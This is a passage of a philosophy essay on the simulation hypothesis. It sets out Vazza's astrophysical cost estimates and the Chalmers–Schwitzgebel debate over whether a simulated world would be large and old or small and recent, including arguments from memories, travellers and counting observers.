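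He says only that if the Boltzmann brain hypothesis could be dismissed as self-undermining, the simulation hypothesis could be too. He rejected that way of dismissing Boltzmann brains, so he does not conclude that the simulation hypothesis undermines itself.

Chalmers denies that people in an ordinary simulation are in the same position as a Boltzmann brain. A Boltzmann brain's beliefs have no connection with its surroundings, whereas people in an ordinary simulation see simulated trees because the trees are there, and remember them because they saw them. He treats tampering with people's minds as a separate sceptical problem, because it could happen without a simulation, but concedes that code may be easier to manipulate than brains.

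Ruth would still need a reason to think that her own simulators do not tamper, and Bostrom's version makes that reason harder to find. He suggests that a simulation that skips some computation could escape detection if the simulators edited the brain of anyone who noticed an inconsistency, restarted from a saved point, or altered instrument readings and data files. Simulators who computed everything in full would have no inconsistencies to hide. The more computation they skip, the more they may have to interfere, so Ruth cannot rely on these shortcuts to argue that simulations are common and then set aside the possibility of tampering.

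Occasional repairs would do little harm to most of her memories, since nobody would need to edit her recollection of an ordinary lunch. A physicist's memory of a strange experimental result is more likely to be edited, and those are the results from which people might have learned something about the outer world.

### What a simulated Earth would cost

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues that a universe with our physics could not simulate ours. He is an astrophysicist, and he begins with a limit on how much information an object can hold. If the object has radius $R$ and total energy $E$, including the energy equivalent of its mass, the limit in bits is

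$$I_{\max}=\frac{2\pi E R}{\hbar c\ln 2},$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $c$ is the speed of light. Erasing one bit at temperature $T$ takes at least $k T\ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Vazza sets $T$ to 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the present temperature of the microwave background, and multiplies the two quantities to estimate the energy needed to store the whole simulation once.

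| What the simulators compute | Smallest detail (cm) | Information (bits) | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe in full | $1.6\times10^{-33}$ | $3.5\times10^{124}$ | $8.9\times10^{101}$ |
| The Earth in full | $1.6\times10^{-33}$ | $9.8\times10^{74}$ | $2.6\times10^{52}$ |
| The Earth at low resolution | $1.2\times10^{-21}$ | $1.65\times10^{51}$ | $4.3\times10^{28}$ |

Simulating the whole universe would take about $3\times10^{30}$ times as much energy as the visible universe contains. To simulate the Earth in full, the simulators would have to convert roughly the mass of a globular cluster, a dense ball of several hundred thousand stars, into energy, then use about the same amount again at every step of the program.

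The low-resolution figure depends on what people have observed. Earthquake waves reveal details of the Earth's interior only if they are larger than about 100 kilometres, so a simulation that had to match only those observations might leave finer details vague. Physicists have also detected extremely energetic neutrinos, which can pass right through the planet, and Vazza argues that a simulation has to be fine enough to represent them everywhere along their path.

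Storing this version would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, and Vazza allows that an advanced civilisation might manage it. He thinks the obstacle is speed. Even a black hole, in theory the fastest possible computer, would be far too slow. According to *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, he finds that simulating one second would take geological epochs.

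Ruth would not notice that her world was running slowly, but simulating a long history would be impractical. If each simulated second took a million years, a single day of Ruth's life would take about 86 billion years, six times the present age of our universe.

The figures for the full Earth are also far higher than simulators would need if they wanted only convincing rocks and oceans. Vazza's formula gives the maximum information that any object of the Earth's size and mass could hold. The Earth has around $10^{50}$ atoms, so his total comes to well over $10^{24}$ bits per atom.

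Bostrom answers that Vazza has estimated the resources for a kind of simulation that nobody needs. Computer games draw a landscape only when a player goes there, and simulators could do the same with planets and particles. In a commentary on Vazza's paper, Edge and Brown (2026) likewise say that simulators have to reproduce people's experiences, not the physics behind them. They report that Vazza briefly considers this possibility and replies that the resources needed would "quickly escalate" once many people shared a consistent world and did experiments in it.

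He has a point, because the results of different experiments have to agree. But his own example is weak evidence that the computation required must grow so much. A program only has to give the physicists at a neutrino detector believable readings, which it could do without tracking any particle through the rock on the other side of the planet. Nobody has calculated how much computation it would take to keep all the world's readings consistent in this way, and Vazza's figures do not settle the question.

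### If the outer world has different physics

Vazza's numbers use the speed of light, the Planck constant and the laws of thermodynamics as measured in our universe, so the limits apply only to simulators whose world has the same physics. He accepts this, and says that only a universe with very different physical properties could simulate some version of ours. Edge and Brown report that he searched for suitable values of the physical constants and found some, all many orders of magnitude away from ours. He thinks science cannot test the question if the laws of the outside world have a different form altogether. He compares us with conscious characters in the arcade game *Pac-Man*, who could not work out that gravity or a third dimension exists.

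Suppose Ruth is unsure what the outer world is like and starts with a credence of 0.25 that she is simulated. She thinks that, if she is simulated, there is a 0.5 chance that the simulators compute all the physical detail and a 0.3 chance that their physics is like ours. If these are independent, there is a 0.15 chance that both are true. Vazza's result rules out that case, so her credence that she is simulated should fall from 0.25 to about 0.22.

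*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that our universe is "definitely not a simulation", whatever the outer computers might be like. Its reasoning is that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can establish, and computers can only run algorithms.

A computer can simulate a world even if no algorithm can answer every question about it. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out, but any laptop can run the game one step at a time. To exclude a simulation, one would have to show that nature takes steps no computer could reproduce, and that people inside could notice the difference. Aaronson, in *On whether we’re living in a simulation*, thinks that what physicists have learned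 about quantum gravity suggests the opposite, that the universe is in some sense a giant computer.

### What observations inside can establish

Birch argues that Ruth cannot set even a minimum for the outer computer's power from the number of operations per second that machines in her world perform. A computer that simulated every one of those operations would have to be at least as powerful as the machines. But the simulators only have to make it seem to somebody that the machines exist, which might mean simulating a single person who has read about them.

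Birch thinks a simulated person could be confident only that the limits of computation allow at least one civilisation to run at least one ancestor-simulation. Even this conclusion is too strong, because an ancestor-simulation contains a whole human history. Ruth can safely conclude from being simulated only that the outer computer can produce her own present experience.

She can learn more if she adds an assumption about how the simulation works. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012), for example, Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage assumed that simulators divide space and time into a rigid grid of cubes, as physicists do when they simulate the particles inside atomic nuclei. Such a grid would limit the energy of cosmic rays, so given the most energetic ones that astronomers have seen, its spacing could be no more than about $2\times10^{-25}$ centimetres.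 The directions from which these rays arrive might also reveal the axes of the grid.

The result is useful because it holds whatever the outer computer is made of, though it does depend on the simulators' method. The three physicists acknowledge that better programming would hide many of the effects they looked for, and Bostrom thinks it would be absurdly wasteful to cover the whole observable universe with a uniform grid. So the observation rules out a simulation on a coarse grid, but not one without a grid.

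Some computations are harder to fake than a distant star. Suppose Ruth rolls dice to choose a number several hundred digits long, and a computer finds two large numbers whose product is that number. She multiplies them herself and gets her number back. A mere picture of a working computer could not produce this result, because something had to supply the right factors. If the simulators did not control the dice, they had to find those factors after she rolled, so the outer computer must be capable of at least that much work.

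Bostrom's 2003 paper recognised results of this kind as an exception to the rule that simulators can fill in unobserved details as they please. Repeated checks by many people would raise the minimum, but each check takes time, during which Ruth has to remember the number she started with and the steps of her multiplication. Simulators who could edit her memory could make her remember that the answer came out right without finding the factors themselves.

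## Whether a simulated world would be large and old or small and recent

Even if simulation realism is true and Ruth's kettle is real, a simulated world might not include Budapest, the Andromeda galaxy or last Monday. Bostrom thought the simulation hypothesis should change few of our ordinary beliefs, because studying the world we see is still the best guide to how the simulators set it up. Schwitzgebel disagrees. He thinks anyone who takes the hypothesis seriously should also take seriously the possibility that the world is much smaller or newer than it looks.

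### Four ways to be small

Schwitzgebel's Size Question is how confident we should be, if we live in a simulation, that it contains more or less everything we care about, with a fairly long past, a fairly long future and billions of people. Optimists think we should be confident. Pessimists, including Schwitzgebel, think there is a substantial chance that the simulation is catastrophically small, so limited that a large share of our everyday beliefs are false. He tentatively suggests a chance of 10%, 50% or 90%.

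A world can be small in four ways, and Ruth would be wrong about different things in each.

| Small in | Example | What Ruth would be wrong about |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Only one city exists, with a false view at its edge | Foreign countries, distant news, perhaps the place where she grew up |
| Minds | Her brother and her neighbours behave normally but feel nothing | Whether anyone else is conscious |
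| Past | The simulation started last night | Monday, her childhood and nearly everyone she thinks has died |
| Future | The simulation stops tonight | Her plans, but nothing that she believes about the past |

Schwitzgebel's lone city has existed for at least a hundred years, and its inhabitants have real conversations with one another. If Ruth lives there and ate Monday's lunch in town, her memory of that lunch is correct. People who cross the city's boundary disappear and later reappear with false memories of having been away.

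Schwitzgebel's example of a world with a short past is a simulation that started on 1 April 2024, the date on his manuscript, with memories, old buildings and fossils already in place. This is Russell's young world with a maker added. The simulation counts as young because little time has passed by its own clocks, however much has passed outside. In a popular essay on the Blog of the APA, *If We’re Living in a Simulation, The Gods Might Be Crazy* (2024), he imagines that an adolescent launched our world ten minutes ago and may destroy it by spilling a drink on the computer.

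One simulation can be small in several of these ways. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated so that one guest from the future can attend. It lasts a single night and at first includes only the people in the building and a few visible from it. If the guest goes for a walk, the program may erase the partygoers and create people for the streets outside. Hanson remarks that a simulated person who knew this would have less reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, since she will never retire and "there is no Ethiopia".

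Events inside a simulation can also cut its future short. If people in Ruth's world began to run detailed simulations of their own, they would add to the load on the outer computer. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* points out that this could exhaust the computer's capacity, or lead the simulators to stop the program first. Ruth's beliefs about Monday would still be true. But if her world also began last night, she could not use the thousands of mornings she remembers as evidence that there will be another.

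### Whether anything could settle the question

One response to the Size Question is that we have no idea what simulators want, what resources they have or how their machines work. Schwitzgebel finds this attitude reasonable but thinks it supports the pessimist, since someone who knows nothing about simulators cannot be confident that they build large worlds.

Another response is that we may take certain beliefs for granted in all our reasoning, such as the belief that billions of people exist. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein call these beliefs hinges. Even they accept that people can give up a hinge, as they gave up "no one has ever walked on the Moon". Schwitzgebel argues that discovering we live in a simulation would be just the sort of event that should make us reconsider our hinges. Ruth has made no such discovery, so perhaps she may go on taking billions of people for granted.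 But the Size Question is about what she should believe *if* she is simulated, so to answer it she has to imagine that she has discovered she is.

The only available evidence comes from the simulations people run. Most are games and small experiments that soon end. Climate models cover the whole planet but represent its people only as totals. In the essay for the Blog of the APA, Schwitzgebel concludes that if our own simulations are any guide, most simulations are neither large nor long-lasting, and that if they are no guide, we know even less. Our simulations seem a poor guide, because their size reflects what present-day computers can do. Even if most simulations are small, most simulated people could live in large ones.

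### Where Ruth's memories would come from

Chalmers thinks that simulators would find it hard to make a small world convincing. Ruth has detailed apparent memories of her family and friends, together with photographs and messages that match them, and even false memories have to come from somewhere. His argument is roughly this:

1. Ruth has rich apparent memories and records of many people, places and earlier times, and these fit together.
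2. The simulators had to generate them somehow.
3. The obvious way to do so, and perhaps the only practical one, is to simulate the people, places and times in question.
4. Whatever the simulators simulate in enough detail is real.
5. So most of what Ruth remembers is real, and her world is not small.

He says the same about fossils. The obvious way to get the right bones into the right rocks is to simulate the history that put them there, and a world made that way would be old.

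Chalmers makes an exception for what he calls tiny simulations. In one, a person wakes from a nap in a dark room with only a vague sense of having lived a life, and the program ends when she begins to go through her memories. Schwitzgebel adds the example of a few dozen people listening to a philosophy talk. Some of them may look up sports news on their phones, but the simulators could probably fake the news for several minutes.

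Chalmers replies that this method could not sustain a simulation through even one day of a person remembering, reading and talking to people. He is probably right, but Ruth knows only from memory that she has had such a day. A tiny simulation would have to supply only the few memories she has in mind at any one time. His reply therefore limits how long a tiny simulation could last, but it does not show that Ruth is not in one now.

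Schwitzgebel's main answer is that simulators could write the memories directly. On his blog in December 2024, he suggested that a program could generate them and check them for consistency, as computer games generate terrain. Games use a formula to produce valleys of the right shape without simulating the rivers that would carve them.

Memories are harder to generate than hills, because Ruth's memory of Monday's lunch has to agree with her brother's memory, the receipt and what the waiter would say. Checking that memories agree would take little computation by Bostrom's standards. Eight billion people with 500 acquaintances each form two trillion pairs. If every pair shared 10,000 memories and each comparison took a billion operations, the total would be $2\times10^{25}$ operations. Bostrom's lowest estimate for simulating every human life is 50 million times as much.

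Writing memories worth checking could take far more work, and nobody knows how much. Chalmers doubts that stock images or faked videos could produce anything as vivid as our memories of close friends. But the simulators wouldn't have to supply whole events, since people in Diamond's study of an art tour recalled at most about a quarter of what had happened. Nor would everyone's memories have to match. If Ruth remembers that her brother ordered soup and he remembers a salad, they will assume one of them has misremembered rather than suspect a simulation.

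Simulators could also take detailed memories from a real past that is not Ruth's. If they were recreating their own history, they could adapt diaries and recordings from the outer world. Or they could copy an existing simulation. Schwitzgebel mentions in another context that a simulator might be able to copy our whole world. Suppose the simulators run one complete history up to Monday night, save it, and start a thousand copies on Tuesday morning with slight variations. Each copy of Ruth remembers a lunch that took place in the original run, and the detail in her memory comes from that lunch. Whether she herself was at the lunch depends on whether a person survives being copied, which philosophers dispute.

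Copying memories weakens Chalmers's argument even if he is right that rich memories require a simulated past. Ruth could conclude that somebody simulated a Monday, but not that she lived through it. Once the simulators had simulated one full history, they could copy memories from it into any number of worlds with short pasts.

Chalmers also appeals to simplicity. Simulators can create a whole universe by specifying a few laws of nature and running the program, whereas a lone city needs a false horizon, invented news and coordinated false memories. Schwitzgebel replies that simple laws are only one kind of simplicity, and that a planet contains far more people and events than a city. He also notes that Chalmers allows that simulators might save money by making only the Earth, with patterns of light in place of distant stars. Simulators who gave up simple laws at the edge of the Solar System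 might do the same at the edge of a city.

Schwitzgebel seems right that simplicity does not settle the matter. A program with only a few laws may be very short and still need an enormous amount of computation to simulate the world from the big bang to the present. Simulators with limited computing power would care more about the amount of computation than the length of the program.

### Travellers and distant callers

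Simulating only one city poses a further difficulty, because its people travel and make phone calls. Chalmers, who lives in New York, asks how the program would produce his detailed memories of a trip to San Francisco. The program would seem to need a detailed model of San Francisco and of his route through it. He then supposes that he remembers a long Zoom conversation with Schwitzgebel, who was apparently in California. If only New York exists, something had to produce Schwitzgebel's side of the conversation, and Chalmers would have noticed a crude imitation.

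So the program would need something close to a full simulation of Schwitzgebel, and of everyone else a New Yorker has talked with at length. Those people would talk about their own friends, some of whom would also appear on video. Chalmers thinks the simulation would quickly grow to billions of people, and that it is hard to find a natural stopping point between a tiny simulation and the whole Earth. He grants that an isolated population in an earlier century might have been easier to simulate alone. The girl in the closed valley, who has only heard stories of cities, could live in a small simulation without much trouble for her simulators.

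This is a good argument that a modern city could not be the only thing the computer simulates, but a weaker one that the rest of the world exists much as the citizens imagine it. Suppose Ruth's brother moves abroad and they talk for ten minutes a week. A program that runs him only during their calls runs him for a thousandth of the time. Before each call it has to make up a week for him to describe, which is a smaller version of the problem of writing memories. According to simulation realism, he is a real person during the calls, but the week he describes did not happen. So distant callers give Ruth more reason to believe in other people than in the places and events they tell her about.

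Simulators might also use something like a large language model to stand in for a caller. Schwitzgebel has built an imitation of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and some people could not tell its short written answers from Dennett's own. Chalmers replies that a model good enough to pass for Dennett in every setting would itself be a high-grade simulation, so the simulators would not have avoided the work. This is true of the caller's mind or behaviour, but a model could describe a convincing walk through San Francisco without anyone simulating the city's streets.

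The simulators could also edit people's minds whenever something went wrong, but Chalmers sets this aside as a separate problem. In his example, a person lives a scripted life in New York among immersive films, while the makers control her choices so that she never leaves the script. He may be unable to rule this out, but he does not count it as living in a simulation.

That is a reasonable way to define the simulation hypothesis, but when Ruth asks whether Monday happened, she has to consider every way in which it might not have, whether or not philosophers would call it a simulation. The restriction also excludes less than it may appear to. It rules out the version of the lone city in which travellers come home with inserted memories, but it does not obviously rule out a short-past simulation, because everyone there began with false memories and nobody's mind has been altered.

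### Counting people

Even if small simulations are common, most simulated people may live in large ones. Suppose simulators make $R$ small simulations, with $n$ people in each, for every large one with $N$ people. The share of simulated people who live in small simulations is

$$\frac{Rn}{Rn+N}.$$

If Ruth is simulated and has no evidence about which of these people she is, it seems her credence that she lives in a small simulation should equal this share. The table gives the result for a large simulation of a billion people.

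| Small simulations for each large one | Share of people in small ones, if each holds one person | Share if each holds a city of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 99.9999% |

Chalmers uses the case of a million single-person simulations to argue that Ruth would almost certainly not be in one of them. Bostrom had made a similar point in 2003 about "me-simulations", which each simulate the life of a single mind. Most simulated people would be in me-simulations only if there were about 100 billion of them for each ancestor-simulation.

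The right-hand column shows that a thousand lone cities for each planet would be enough to put half of all simulated people in lone cities. The numbers make it unlikely that Ruth is alone, but they give her much less reason to think she doesn't live in a lone city. To rule that out, Chalmers has to rely on his argument about travellers and callers.

The count includes only conscious people. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that many simulations may contain a single conscious person surrounded by others who have no minds. Such simulations might need fewer resources to run, or simulators might prefer them because fewer people can suffer. Chalmers replies by imagining a million such simulations, each with one conscious person and 999,999,999 others who feel nothing, alongside one ordinary simulation with a billion conscious people. The ordinary simulation contains a thousand times as many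 conscious people as the other million combined.

It is also uncertain whether anything could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. Bostrom doubted that it could, and added that it was not clear how much less computation such "shadow-people" would need. Chalmers thinks, though not with certainty, that the laws of nature would make a complete functional copy of a human brain conscious. He finds it harder to rule out an unconscious system that only behaves like a person. If convincing behaviour always came with consciousness, a long conversation would give Ruth good evidence of other minds. In a ten-minute simulation, however, she might only seem to remember having had such a conversation.

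### Whether large simulations cost too much

Schwitzgebel accepts that the number of people matters, but replies that large simulations probably require far more resources, so there may be very few of them. Chalmers answers that he has already accounted for this by allowing a million small simulations for each large one.

Chalmers has the stronger argument as long as simulating brains takes most of the computing power. A planet with a billion people then takes about as much as a billion single-person simulations of the same length, and it contains as many people. If simulators use half of their computing power for single-person simulations, half of the simulated people will be in them.

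There is a stronger version of Schwitzgebel's objection, which is that simulators might be unable to afford any large simulation at all. Suppose Ruth is 90% confident that there is one large simulation for every million single-person ones, and 10% confident that there are no large ones. Her credence that she is alone, if she is simulated, is then

$$0.9\times0.001+0.1\times1\approx0.101.$$

However many people a large simulation would hold, this figure cannot fall below 0.1, because in the other case nobody has made one.

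That calculation assumes that the number of people is not itself evidence about which case is true, and philosophers who study self-location disagree about this. Self-location is the problem of how confident to be about which person one is, or what time it is. Schwitzgebel cites Peter Lewis and Don Fallis, who compare simulations with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, making her forget the first waking before the second. "Halfers" think that when she wakes she should be 1/2 confident that the coin landed heads, as she was before the experiment. "Thirders" think she should be 1/3 confident, because only one of the three possible wakings goes with heads.

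Lewis and Fallis treat the thirder view as orthodox. They argue that combining it with the premises of Bostrom and Chalmers should make us almost certain, rather than moderately confident, that we are in a simulation. Thirder reasoning also affects the Size Question, because it gives extra weight to hypotheses on which more people exist. Suppose there are a million single-person simulations whether or not there is also a planet of a billion people. Thirder reasoning would then lower Ruth's credence that there are no large simulations from 10% to about 0.01%, and her credence that she is alone to about 0.1%.

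An optimist should be reluctant to depend on this rule, because it would favour any theory, however strange, on which there were vastly more people. Bostrom relies on a weaker principle, under which people divide their credence among the observers they might be, without favouring hypotheses on which there are more observers. That principle alone leaves Ruth's doubt about whether large simulations exist at 10%.

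### Populous worlds with a short past

From counting people, Ruth can conclude that she probably lives in a world with many inhabitants, but not that this world existed before last night. A simulation of eight billion people has the same number of people on Tuesday whether the program started with the big bang or at midnight. Chalmers divides most of his credence between large simulations and tiny ones, so he needs his argument about the source of memories to rule out simulations that are large but recent.

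If the simulators could get the memories with little computation, counting people would even favour short pasts. Bostrom's 100 billion lives of 50 years make about $1.8\times10^{15}$ days of human life. If simulating brains takes nearly all the computation, the computation needed for that history could instead run eight billion people for one day about 228,000 times. If the simulators used equal amounts of computation on one full history and on these one-day worlds, far more people would live in the one-day worlds.

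| What Ruth counts | Share belonging to one-day worlds |
|---|---|
| People | 99.995% |
| Days of experience | 50% |
| Days of experience with today's date, if all the one-day worlds depict today | 99.9996% |

Counting people favours the one-day worlds because each person there takes only a day of computation, whereas a person in the full history takes fifty years. If Ruth counts days of experience instead, the advantage disappears because a long life counts for more than a short one. Counting experience also makes solitude less likely. A million people who each exist for ten minutes have about four ten-billionths as much experience as a billion people who each live for fifty years.

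But Ruth knows, or thinks she knows, the date. If she ought to compare herself only with people who have the same evidence, as Carroll recommended for Boltzmann brains, the last row is the relevant one. Its figure depends on what interests the simulators, and would return to 50% if they spread their one-day worlds evenly over all the days of human life.

Simulators might prefer a particular period. *Our Reality* suggests that a powerful AI that expected to meet AIs from elsewhere might simulate the evolved species that build such systems, to predict what its rivals would value. It could be most interested in the decades just before a species builds such an AI, and might start the simulation there. Chalmers thinks that scientific and predictive aims give simulators clearer reasons to make large worlds than tiny ones. Predicting the values of rival AIs would require simulating a great many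 people, but not necessarily a long past. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues more generally that simulators might learn what they need from simulations with shorter histories and no conscious beings.

It is unclear whether there is a correct thing to count. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that no way of assigning purely self-locating credences is rationally compelling, partly because of Bertrand's paradox, in which the principle of indifference gives different probabilities depending on how one divides up the possibilities. If all we know about a cube is that its sides are between 0 and 2 centimetres long, the probability that they are shorter than 1 centimetre is 1/2 if we treat equal ranges of length as equally likely, but 1/8 if we treat equal ranges of volume as equally likely.

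Bostrom thought his principle escaped the paradox because it concerns only which observer one is. But an observer could be a whole person or a person at a moment, and Ruth's answer is 99.995% or 50% depending on which she chooses. This supports Adlam's doubts. If there is no right choice, the pessimist cannot use the first row to show that the world is probably new, and Chalmers cannot use a count of people to show that it is probably large.

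Bostrom also considered simulators who leave out parts of people's lives and give them false memories of the missing time. He noted that this would be a far-fetched solution to the problem of evil, since the simulators could leave out all the suffering and supply only memories of it, though nobody could believe they had done so while in pain.

Suppose the simulators run one day of Ruth's life in every seven and invent her memories of the other six. Her world would have its full population, so counting people gives her no reason to think she isn't in it. She would be right that she existed before today, and right about her age by the calendar. But each ordinary day she remembers would have only a one in seven chance of having happened.

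### How far apart the two philosophers are

Chalmers has a fairly high credence that if we are in a simulation, it is large. He calls this tentative, and would probably allow at least a one in ten chance that it is small, which Schwitzgebel counts as substantial. So they are close on the Size Question, although Chalmers hesitates to agree that we should hope we are not in a simulation.

They disagree much more about whether we are simulated at all. Chalmers puts the probability at 25% or more, and Schwitzgebel at between 0.1% and 1%. If Chalmers multiplies his two figures, he should be at least 2.5% confident that he lives in a small simulation. Even if Schwitzgebel chose the highest of his suggested figures, 90%, his credence would be at most 0.9%. So Chalmers has more reason than Schwitzgebel to worry that much of the world is missing, although he is more optimistic about the size of a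 simulated world.

Neither figure is the probability that Ruth's Monday did not happen. If the simulated world is a single city that has run for a century, she and her brother did have lunch, and only the foreign news they talked about was invented. If it has eight billion people but started last night, neither they nor anyone else has ever eaten lunch in its many restaurants.
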